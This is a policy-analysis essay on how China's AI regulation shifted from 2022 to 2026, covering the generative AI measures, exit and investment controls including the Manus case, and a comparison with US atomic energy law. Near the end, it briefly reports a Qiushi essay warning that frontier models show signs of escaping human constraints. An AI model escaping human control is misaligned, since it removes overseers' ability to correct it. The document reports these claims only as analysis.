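In January 2023 Guo Shuqing, the central bank's party secretary, said that the rectification of 14 large technology companies was basically complete (The China Project, *The tech crackdown is officially over*, 2023). He wanted them to do well in "leading economic growth, creating more jobs, and competing globally" (KTVZ, *China’s crackdown on tech giants is ‘basically’ over, top official says*). On July 7 regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) and closed an investigation that had lasted more than two years (Chen and Liu, *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*, 2023). The securities regulator announced that the work had shifted to "normalised supervision" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). The Politburo had used almost the same phrase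 14 months earlier.

The leadership decided to wind up the platform campaign about five months before the chip controls and seven months before ChatGPT, so worry about American AI can't explain that decision, though it may have hastened the last steps. The easing did not extend to AI. The CAC published draft rules on deep synthesis in January 2022 and completed them that November, in a year when the economy was already in trouble.

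### The draft and final rules for chatbots

At least some senior officials knew early on that China was behind in chatbots. In March 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, told reporters that matching OpenAI's results would be hard. He compared it to football, in which everyone dribbles and shoots but few play as well as Lionel Messi.

The CAC nevertheless responded to ChatGPT by proposing its strictest AI rules so far. It published the draft 132 days after ChatGPT's release, on April 11, 2023. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) translates it in full. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), seven agencies issued a much milder final text on July 10. It took effect on August 15. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* compares the two versions clause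 by clause.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China, including those from abroad |
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
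| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it and report it to the CAC |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fine |
| Security assessment and registration | Every public service, before launch | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |

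The draft's requirement that generated content be true worried developers most. A language model predicts likely words and learns from millions of websites, so no company can guarantee that every sentence is accurate. It is also unclear what it would mean for an image to be true. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, gives the example of a drawing of a dragon, which shows nothing real but may be faithful to folklore. A company would have broken the draft rule whenever false content got through, but it breaks the final rule only if its precautions are inadequate, which a competent company can avoid.

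The narrower scope may have mattered as much. A company can now build and test a model, or use one inside a factory, without coming under these measures. Brussee counts this among the core reversals. But the draft's Chinese wording is ambiguous and can be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. On that reading, the final text clarified the scope but barely narrowed it. The deep synthesis rules also stayed in force, and Sun and Zeng note that they apply to services for businesses as well as for the public.

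The change in fines mattered little, because the draft's maximum was only about $14,500. The CAC had fined Didi roughly 80,000 times as much under data laws that the new measures left in place. Companies gained more when the CAC dropped the threat to terminate their services. They also gained, at their users' expense, when it removed a ban on profiling people from what they typed. Inside Privacy lists this among several deletions.

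The final text is stricter than the draft in a few places. According to Sun and Zeng, inspectors can demand the training data and algorithms themselves, whereas the draft required only descriptions of them. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules, and users as well as providers must now uphold "Core Socialist Values".

### Who changed the text

Few people expected such a revision. Brussee found that none of the ten specialists who discussed the draft in a DigiChina forum explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul.

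Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had an obvious interest in looser rules because it had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft came out. It lobbied quietly for changes. Sun and Zeng also credit feedback from the phone maker Xiaomi, from SenseTime, Megvii and other facial recognition companies, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. Scholars held round tables and published proposed amendments. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, titled an analysis of the final rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". This was a clever argument under Xi because it let people make the case for looser rules in the language of national security. Brussee suggests that companies may have made the same case to the CAC, arguing that losing ground to the United States was as much of a security risk as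 uncontrolled chatbots.

Other parts of the government resisted too. Sheehan, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), says that agencies concerned with the economy and competition with the United States told the CAC it could not sacrifice the whole AI industry to censorship. Sheehan is paraphrasing and names no officials. If the account is right, the same agencies cared about both the economy and competition with the United States, which makes it harder to say which concern influenced the CAC.

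The CAC issued the draft alone. The NDRC signed the final text second, ahead of the ministries of education, science, industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of influence, since it affects budgets and careers. But Sheehan explained in 2023 that the CAC usually writes a draft by itself and brings in other agencies at the end, so the seven signatures do not prove that the CAC lost an argument. Still, neither the NDRC nor the science ministry had signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis, and the final text added articles on promoting AI, with support for shared computing power and public training data. Sun and Zeng expect the NDRC and the science and industry ministries to take charge of that work.

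The NDRC, an economic planning agency, later gained a say in new regulations more generally. Before issuing a regulation, officials must assess how it would affect the economy, particularly business confidence, through what the party calls "consistency evaluations". The NDRC would not otherwise have seen these rules until late, though the CAC kept its authority over content.

Brussee tested whether this case fits a pattern by comparing the drafts and final versions of 25 CAC documents finalized by the end of 2023. One of the two similarity scores was the proportion of all distinct words in the two versions that appeared in both, so a score of 1 means identical vocabulary. The median was 0.53 for documents on subjects where the CAC probably had weak preferences, such as consumer protection, and 0.78 for those where it probably had strong ones, such as censorship and critical infrastructure.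 The generative AI measures were the second most heavily amended and had the second-highest number of issuing agencies.

In general, the more agencies signed a document, the less its final version resembled the draft. The correlations were −0.25 and −0.38 on the two measures, so the number of agencies accounts for only about 6 to 14 percent of the variation, although the relationship is much stronger without one document that 13 agencies issued jointly. The causation could also be reversed, if ministries sign because a revision has given them responsibilities. Similarity scores also can't distinguish loosening from tightening. Brussee accepts that 25 documents are too few to isolate causes, and that some changes may have come from private negotiations rather than public comments.

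The dates make private negotiation quite likely. Comments closed on May 10, and the CAC approved the final version internally on May 23, according to Sun and Zeng. Thirteen days is very little time to read submissions, rewrite the core of a regulation and consult six agencies. Either much of the bargaining took place while the consultation was still open, or it continued after the formal approval.

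### What stayed strict

Chatbots still had to uphold the party's values, and most companies with a public chatbot had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. TC260, a technical standards committee linked to the CAC, then wrote detailed requirements for training data and for "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These standards made it clearer how to get approval, but meeting them took developers a lot of work.

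The CAC also enforced the rules more strictly than their softened text suggested. Before visiting an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Sheehan expected the CAC to be fairly hands-off. But entrepreneurs there described constant testing of their models and said the CAC changed its mind daily or weekly about what content was unacceptable, according to Colville's interview.

The number of registered services is the main statistical evidence of easing. Companies registered 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, which Singer and Sheehan describe as approval at an accelerating rate. The annual total almost quadrupled, but the measures applied for only four and a half months of 2023. The monthly rate rose by about 40 percent, from about 14 services to 20. That increase could reflect more companies building chatbots. To show easing, one would need to know how many applications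 the CAC rejected, how long applicants waited and whether the tests became easier.

The counts fit a working licensing system at least as well. Eleven companies had approval by September 4, 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, so the CAC was evidently willing to let products onto the market. It also kept the power to block them. China built up this form of release review while it was trying to catch up.

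Whether the rules became looser therefore depends on the starting point. They were much looser than the April draft, which never took effect. But developers of public chatbots had more to do in 2024 than under the rules in force when ChatGPT came out, including new duties on training data. The standing hypothesis can explain why the CAC softened its draft. It less easily explains why a government that knew it was behind wrote such a strict draft and then kept most of the apparatus. A simpler explanation for both is that chatbots were a new threat to censorship.

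Singer and Sheehan also offer a reason for the softening that involves neither standing nor growth. A chatbot's forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. If officials came to see chatbots as less dangerous than they had feared, they had less reason to control them strictly.

### The delayed AI law and the private economy

In June 2023, between the draft and the final measures, the State Council announced that it would start preparing a national AI law that year. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August. The project then slowed, and by September 2024 Sheehan thought a draft was probably at least two years away, because the government already had three AI regulations and wanted to encourage innovation. According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*,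 China still has no unified AI law and regulates particular uses through "small-incision" rules.

The delay fits a looser mood, but it also had a practical reason. Sheehan told Colville that Chinese policymakers worried about spending years on a law that would immediately be out of date. The European Union had to rethink its AI Act in the final stages when ChatGPT appeared. A government confident of its lead might have hesitated for the same reason. The party was also still interested in control, since its Central Committee called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety.

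On February 17, 2025, Xi met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, which had released R1 four weeks earlier. Ma's invitation was a sign to other business owners that the party had forgiven the best-known target of the crackdown. On April 30 the national legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on May 20. It promises private companies equal treatment, restricts arbitrary fines and the seizure of assets, and supports their participation in national technology projects. It also requires them to support the party's leadership. Most of its protections concern local officials who pressure businesses for money, so it did little to change the CAC's rules for AI.

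The justice ministry and the NDRC had published a draft of that law in October 2024, three months before R1, when the economy was weak and American models were clearly ahead. The government did not drop or toughen it after R1 restored confidence, though it could have. Xi's meeting is better evidence of how the leadership weighed growth against standing, because it took place after R1. By then confidence had returned but growth had not recovered, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The leadership chose to reassure private business, as one would expect if growth mattered more than standing.

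In March 2025 the CAC adopted rules that require labels on AI-generated content. It had published a draft of them in September 2024, before R1, and they continued work it had begun with its deep synthesis rules. These dates don't support Singer and Sheehan's view that the labelling rules were a sign of control returning along with the government's confidence.

### Separating technological worry from a weak economy

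The two motives are nearly impossible to separate in the summer of 2023. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June, the month before the final measures came out, and Chinese chatbots were clearly behind ChatGPT. Either fact would have given the NDRC a reason to object to the draft.

Platform companies got relief in the spring of 2022, when only the economy had changed, while AI rules kept tightening through the same slump and softened only after ChatGPT. This is limited evidence that a weak economy was not enough to move the AI rules, and awareness of the American lead is a good candidate for the missing factor. But ChatGPT showed officials both that American labs were ahead and that language models might become a huge industry. Brussee observes that the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes had affected few development interests. A planner who cared only about growth might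 therefore have ignored the deepfake rules in 2022 and fought the chatbot rules in 2023.

The CAC's rules on data exports favour the economic explanation. In 2022 the CAC required security assessments for data that companies sent abroad, and its local offices granted only a handful of licences in the first year or two. Brussee reports that it reversed many of the restrictions in March 2024. The rules hampered ordinary cross-border business and had little to do with China's position in the AI race. The CAC could therefore loosen rules in a similar way without a technological shock.

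In August 2023, a month after it softened the chatbot rules, the CAC published draft rules that would restrict the use of facial recognition, a field in which Chinese companies led the world. This fits the standing hypothesis, which predicts that regulators will tighten rules where the country leads and relax them where it lags. However, public complaints about privacy had been building for years and may be enough to explain the draft.

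The best evidence would be what the NDRC and the science ministry told the CAC between April and July 2023, but the CAC does not publish the comments it receives on its drafts. Comments mainly about OpenAI and the chip controls would suggest that technological worry was the main influence on the final text, while comments about jobs and investment would suggest it was the weak economy.

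## China's limits on AI staff, investment and company sales, 2025 to 2026

Beijing's decisions after July 2025 are the first Chinese evidence that could not have shaped Singer and Sheehan's account. Over the next 16 months, Beijing tightened control, as they had forecast it might, mostly over people, money and companies leaving the country.

### DeepSeek after R1

The first restrictions came slightly before the forecast. DeepSeek was a small start-up connected to a Chinese hedge fund when it released R1 in January 2025. The model's success seems to have surprised China's leaders. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. Singer and Sheehan of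 the Carnegie Endowment, who collected these press reports, add that the authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, where they might reveal sensitive information.

Singer and Sheehan read this as the most visible sign so far that government control was returning along with confidence. But these were exit controls, and none of them limited what DeepSeek could build or sell. Officials were promoting its product. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, doctors used them to help draw up treatment plans, and officials used them in searches for missing people. DeepSeek also published its models openly, so anyone abroad could download them even though some of the company's engineers could not travel.

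Investor screening probably had little effect on DeepSeek because a hedge fund backed it. Many other Chinese AI companies were struggling to raise money without American investors, and US Treasury rules on investment in China made this harder. Moving abroad was an obvious solution for them.

### The sale and return of Manus

Butterfly Effect, the developer of Manus, took that route. The company started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched the Manus agent, a program that browses the web and writes reports for users. Two months later the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid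 Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). On December 29, 2025, Meta bought it for more than $2 billion, about four times its earlier valuation.

Beijing still considered Manus a Chinese company, though American investors no longer did. China's commerce ministry announced an assessment on January 8, 2026, ten days after the purchase, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to press reports cited in CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese organisation that advises exporters on security controls.

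On April 27 the NDRC announced that the office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to revoke it. The official text, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives only "laws and regulations" as a reason. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) calls the decision a surprise move, weeks before a high-profile summit.

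The legal route was odd because the review office screens foreign investment coming into China, and the company Meta had bought was based in Singapore. In effect, officials used a rule on inbound investment to stop a Chinese-built company from leaving.

Undoing Meta's completed purchase of Manus took four months. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out the product, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. A week later, early investors, including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, planned to pay $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which cites The Information, an American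 technology publication.

On August 11 Manus told some users to back up their work because it would delete anything generated since the day of the sale. Manus said it had "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By early September the founders were running Manus as an independent company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Its ownership was still unsettled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder. None of these accounts reports the Chinese state taking a share.

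The fullest semi-official explanation came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its commentary's title reassures readers that prohibiting the Manus acquisition does not prohibit AI companies from going abroad. The commentary concedes that the decision was unusual in timing and force, and attributes this to international competition in AI entering a "white-hot stage". A government could give that explanation whether it felt ahead or behind. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an American model with unusual hacking ability, appeared in April, the same month as the decision, and may have hardened it, but it can't have started the inquiry, which was already three months old.

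### Outbound investment rules

On April 17, ten days before the Manus order, the State Council approved a regulation on outbound investment. It published the text on June 1, and the rules took effect on July 1 (Freshfields, *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation*, 2026). The regulation's 34 articles replace scattered rules from three agencies and give individual residents their first legal basis for investing abroad (Kam, *The Chinese State Goes Abroad*, 2026).

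Two articles bear directly on AI companies. Article 13 bars investors from moving restricted technology or data abroad without permission. It covers sending engineers overseas, training people there and giving technical guidance across a border, even if no files are exported. Article 15 sets up security reviews for outbound investments and for later transfers of the assets involved. Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) warns that deals made entirely outside China may now need review, wherever the companies are registered. The law firm expects this to make "offshore washing", its term for the kind of restructuring Manus carried out, hard to sustain.

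The fines are small. An investor who makes a prohibited investment is ordered to stop, dispose of the assets and give up any illegal gains. Ignoring that order brings a fine of 0.5 to 1 percent of the investment, according to the English text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*. On a $2 billion investment, the maximum would be $20 million. The forced sale and a possible ban of one to three years on investing abroad are much bigger threats. The regulation sets no fine amount for people who defy a security review.

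How much of this is new is debatable. Rajah & Tann, a Singapore law firm, points out that the regulation creates no new system of export approvals and mainly gathers existing duties into one framework, so that companies can't avoid them by the way they structure a deal. The rules are still tighter for companies that had relied on such structures.

Drafting of the rules began well before Meta bought Manus, though the sale may have influenced the later drafts. In the official explanation, translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, officials say that the State Council's work plan for 2025 already called for this legislation. Drafting took more than a year and included three rounds of consultation with over 100 government bodies and public organisations. Neither the regulation nor the official explanation mentions the Manus case.

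Confidence after DeepSeek released R1 also doesn't explain why work on the regulation began. Officials present the regulation as carrying out decisions of two party plenums, the first held in July 2024, six months before R1 came out. Drafters could still have added the technology clauses after the release.

China had imposed similar limits before, when its government saw itself as behind in technology. In late 2016, money leaving the country was draining the national reserves and weakening the currency, so regulators informally curbed large purchases of foreign hotels, property and sports businesses. In 2017 the State Council sorted outbound investments into encouraged, restricted and prohibited categories, and from 2018 the NDRC extended its rules to offshore companies under Chinese control. Kam's account of this history doesn't mention technological standing, and the controls can be explained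 without it. These years fell within Singer and Sheehan's permissive Go-Go Era, so the government can evidently tighten controls on capital while keeping conduct rules loose.

Worry about capital leaving China may have played a part in 2026 too. IANS's *China’s new ‘digital iron curtain’* (2026) connects the new controls to the foreign assets that Chinese companies, individuals and state lenders built up from the 2025 trade surplus of about $1.2 trillion. But official figures show no obvious surge in outbound direct investment, which was only 3.9 percent higher in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier (gov.cn, 2026).

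### Exit rules and travel approvals

New rules on leaving and entering China followed. The State Council approved them on June 29 and published them on July 31, and they took effect on September 15, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Many of the 19 articles cover warnings to tourists, false visa applications and the registration of travel agents, which have little to do with technology.

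The provision that matters for AI is in Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). It lets the commerce ministry and other departments forbid a citizen to leave the country for violating export control, technology trade or other regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article states no time limit for this ban, although its exit bans for other offences last from six months to three years. Officials must normally give the reasons in writing, but Article 6 lets them withhold the reasons if an explanation might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

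CISTEC reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for bans like the one reported against Manus's chief executive, even where nobody has broken a specific export control law. The article's wording is somewhat narrower than that reading because it requires some violation, though "other regulations" could cover a great deal. In *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, however, 宋 and 管 (2026) stress that the rules introduce no general requirement to get approval before leaving.

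Some people in China's AI industry now need official approval to travel. On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended travel controls to well-known start-up founders and to the heads of important companies in AI and other strategic fields (summarised for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk in 黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*). The spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives must get permission even for short trips. Leading AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies had come under similar restrictions earlier in the year. Bloomberg's sources expected the authorities to add more people over time, but they did not describe a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted employee's family. There was no evidence that the Manus sale had prompted the new restrictions.

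Article 4 can't be the basis for this, since a spouse who wants to take a week's holiday hasn't violated anything. A better precedent is the similar limits that executives of state-owned companies and scientists in sensitive fields have long faced. Beijing appears to be treating the senior staff of private AI companies more like state employees without changing who owns the companies. The published regulations are therefore a poor guide to how much control Beijing actually exercises.

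### Conduct rules at home

In September 2026 the CAC began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer. The Information broke the news in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Anthropic had alleged, in a 154-page report published on September 10, that the two labs were sending sensitive user data to its Claude models. In Anthropic's account, the labs passed questions from their chatbots' users to Claude without telling anyone. CAC officials visited both companies and questioned managers and employees, according to *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a summary of the Western reports by the Russian state agency Sputnik. The government feared that military, police and company data had ended up with an American firm.

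Anthropic also accused Moonshot of distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The CAC seems less concerned about that. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that the inquiry does not focus on Alibaba, whose distillation campaign was larger. A regulator trying to discipline the whole AI industry would probably not have passed over its biggest target. Like the Didi case, this is a data security matter, and the CAC was again worried about something valuable leaving the country.

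Other conduct rules grew more gradually. The labelling rules the CAC adopted in March 2025 took effect that September. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, and added an article on AI. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, including duties to watch for addiction. Singer and Sheehan also include among these measures the CAC's plan for digital identity cards, which would leave companies with less information about their users and the state with more. These measures extend a system that was already expanding in 2022 and 2023, when China thought it was behind in chatbots, so it is hard to attribute them to a change in China's confidence in 2025.

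On November 3, 2026, the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. In 2023, rules for chatbots softened as the NDRC's influence grew. If the agency now wants more law, either the economic case for leaving companies alone has weakened or it sees a danger it did not see then. The announcement is weak evidence of a change, though, because the State Council made a similar promise in June 2023 that went unfulfilled for years.

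That month Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay and the NDRC's emphasis on safety standards both suggest that concern about danger is the motive for new legislation. That concern would also explain why the push came in late 2026, when models were far more capable, and not in early 2025, when Chinese confidence had just recovered.

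### What leaders believed, and how large the gap was

Singer and Sheehan infer the leadership's new confidence in early 2025 mainly from its behaviour, such as inviting AI pioneers to high-level meetings and urging local governments to put AI to use. The best direct evidence is mixed. At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi praised China's progress but told colleagues to recognise the remaining gaps and redouble their efforts. He also warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

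| Date | Official or semi-official view | Control at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | New confidence after R1, as outside analysts read it | Restrictions on DeepSeek's investors and staff |
| April 2025 | Progress, but gaps to close and unprecedented risks | Work on outbound investment rules |
| April 2026 | AI competition entering a "white-hot stage" | Order to undo the Manus sale |
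| June 2026 | Rising geopolitical risks and ever more intense competition | Publication of the outbound investment rules |
| September 2026 | China and the United States are both major AI powers | Exit rules, CAC inquiry, approvals for families |
| November 2026 | Frontier models could escape human control | Promise of faster AI legislation |

The view for June 2026 comes from the officials' explanation of the investment rules, and the view for September comes from Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson. Mao was responding to American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. Mao attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance and open cooperation. A spokesperson could hardly have said anything else, so the remark is weak evidence of what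 Xi believes.

None of these statements describes China as ahead. The most confident places it alongside the United States, and several describe a contest that China might lose. They fit the hypothesis only if "ahead" can mean "no longer far behind". Singer and Sheehan's account uses this looser meaning, since it treats catching up as enough to restore confidence. But a government that feels nearly level is not evidence for the general claim about governments that feel ahead.

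The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the measure. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests in which the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. The lead was clear but not overwhelming, and the agency had an interest in finding one.

The difference in computing power is far greater. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is among China's largest sites, but comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the countries, since China may spread its chips more widely. Still, the reason Epoch gives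 for the difference applies to the whole country. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use energy less efficiently.

Epoch published its estimate in November 2026, after the exit controls were in place, so the estimate could not have influenced them. But Chinese leaders did not need it to know that chips were short. By mid-2025 there was already talk that a shortage might delay DeepSeek's next model. Leaders could feel fairly secure if they judged China's standing by its models but not if they judged it by its chips, and the hypothesis leaves open which measure should count.

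### Confidence, scarce talent or retaliation

If confidence explains the exit controls, China imposed them because it now has something worth guarding. The timing fits, because the restrictions on DeepSeek's staff followed a success. The regulation on outbound investment also fits, though more broadly, because it covers every industry. Kam observes that Chinese capital now flows abroad in fields where the country is strong, such as batteries and electric vehicles. Article 13 gives Chinese companies a legal ground for refusing to hand their technology to host countries. Kam expects this to make Chinese investment less attractive to developing countries, which often want mainly to acquire the technology. Only a government fairly sure of its position would accept that loss of appeal.

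DeepSeek and Alibaba have released powerful AI models that anyone, including Americans, can download for free. Beijing has instead restricted the people who know how to build the next one. If it were protecting a lead, it would presumably start by restricting the models. One could argue that China loses little by giving models away, because they spread its influence and are soon out of date. That would still make skilled people the scarce resource, and a country can be short of them whether it is ahead or behind.

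Scarcity also explains why the travel limits extend to families, which the other two motives do not. An engineer whose spouse and children are in China is likely to return from a conference. Requiring approval for the whole family's travel makes emigration much harder while still letting the engineer do business abroad, but it does nothing to punish Washington.

The best evidence of retaliation is in the second half of the outbound investment regulation. Articles 23 to 25 let the government investigate foreign barriers to Chinese investment, restrict trade in response and bar foreign companies from doing business with China. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) describes the regulation as a serious new weapon of economic coercion. The official newspaper China Daily presents it as defence. Its *New rules to protect overseas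 investments* (2026) mentions the Dutch government's takeover of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in late 2025, and a Panamanian court ruling that cost a Hong Kong company its contract to run two ports at the canal. Both disputes arose after work on the regulation had begun, and neither was about American chip controls. The Manus order hurt an American company at a useful moment before a summit, but it also hurt Manus's founders and its Chinese backers, who had to find money to buy back what they had already sold.

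Scarce talent therefore best explains the restrictions on people, and retaliation explains part of the investment rules. Confidence is consistent with most of what happened but isn't needed to explain it. In the earlier model, confidence raises b for exit controls. But a government that feels behind should also want more exit controls if it thinks keeping its engineers will speed up its labs, because s is then positive. So tighter exit controls don't show whether a government feels confident or behind.

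Exit controls may slow Chinese labs. Bloomberg suggests that engineers may now have to decide early in their careers whether to enter a sensitive field in China or go abroad while they still can. Bloomberg Law expected the Manus order to discourage activity in the AI sector, and founders who cannot sell to a foreign buyer have less reason to start a company. If the Chinese government knew the controls could slow its labs and imposed them anyway, it was willing to sacrifice some speed, as the hypothesis predicts of a confident state. The evidence on timing is too thin to say that it knew. If Chinese labs fell visibly further behind, the government's response would be a clearer test. A confident government should relax the travel approval requirement, while one afraid of losing its engineers should extend it to more people.

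## Atomic energy and the commercial internet in the United States

American leaders have twice been more confident of a technological lead than Chinese leaders seem to have been about AI. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and its companies dominated the commercial internet in the 1990s. The federal government owned almost everything important in atomic energy, but it withdrew from the internet and left private companies to run it. Since leaders were confident in both cases, something else must explain why the government kept control of one technology and not the other.

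### The state monopoly of 1946

President Harry Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the first U.S. atomic energy law, on August 1, 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five members, and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country. This material was mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor. The Commission could lend it to researchers and doctors. The Commission also owned every plant that produced the material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

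The Act did allow commercial use under licence, after a report to Congress and a 90-day wait. But no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. A uranium reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium, which is fissionable, so a private power station that used one could not be licensed.

Congress also barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and it revoked existing patents of this kind and compensated their owners. Inventors could still patent an invention that had other uses, but the patent gave no rights over the invention's use in those two fields. Anyone who made a relevant discovery generally had 60 days to report it to the Commission or apply for a patent.

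The Act's secrecy rules went furthest. Information is normally public unless an official classifies it, but the Act made "restricted data" secret from the moment somebody thought of it until the Commission decided that publication was safe. Restricted data covered the design and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Commission could not share industrial information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb during the war, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

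The Act was severe, but it did not nationalize an existing industry. The government had created the atomic industry during the war through the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the bomb, with private companies working as contractors. The Commission continued to use contractors. Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. One weakness of the nuclear comparisons that today's AI labs make is that there was no private atomic company to seize.

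The timing fits the standing hypothesis, since the country was ahead and state control was nearly complete. But danger explains the law at least as well. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, attribute the law's wide acceptance to the legacy of a secret weapons project and to anxiety about the Soviet Union. They note that some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had opposed big government throughout their careers, championed the state monopoly. The War Department had also begun planning in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb.

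### No quick loosening after the Soviet test

In September 1949 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the month before, which makes this loss of standing unusually easy to date. The United States had lost its monopoly, but it still had far more bombs, so its leaders had no reason to think they were behind. If a shrinking lead makes governments loosen control, the US government should have loosened its control of the atomic industry soon afterwards.

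The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 delayed the opening of atomic energy to private industry, which had barely begun. In 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had set up a group of industrialists to look for commercial possibilities in its secret work. In the same month as the test, the Commission let a committee under Philip Sporn, a power company president, examine secret information on reactors. After the test, weapons took priority over any wider role for industry. Uranium was scarce, and in January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal left the Commission in February and in June complained in *Collier's* that no Soviet industry was "more completely owned by the state" than the American atomic industry.

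The government made its first concession to industry 16 months after it discovered the Soviet test, in large part because of the demand for weapons. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto proposed that the company pay to build reactors that would make both electricity and plutonium. The electricity would cost too much to compete with coal, but the government would cover the difference by buying the plutonium for bombs. In January 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that selected companies could study its reactor data, once their staff had security clearance, and report on what they might build, but it did not let them build anything. Dual-purpose reactors never became a private industry, and according to the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, only one ever operated in the United States, at Hanford.

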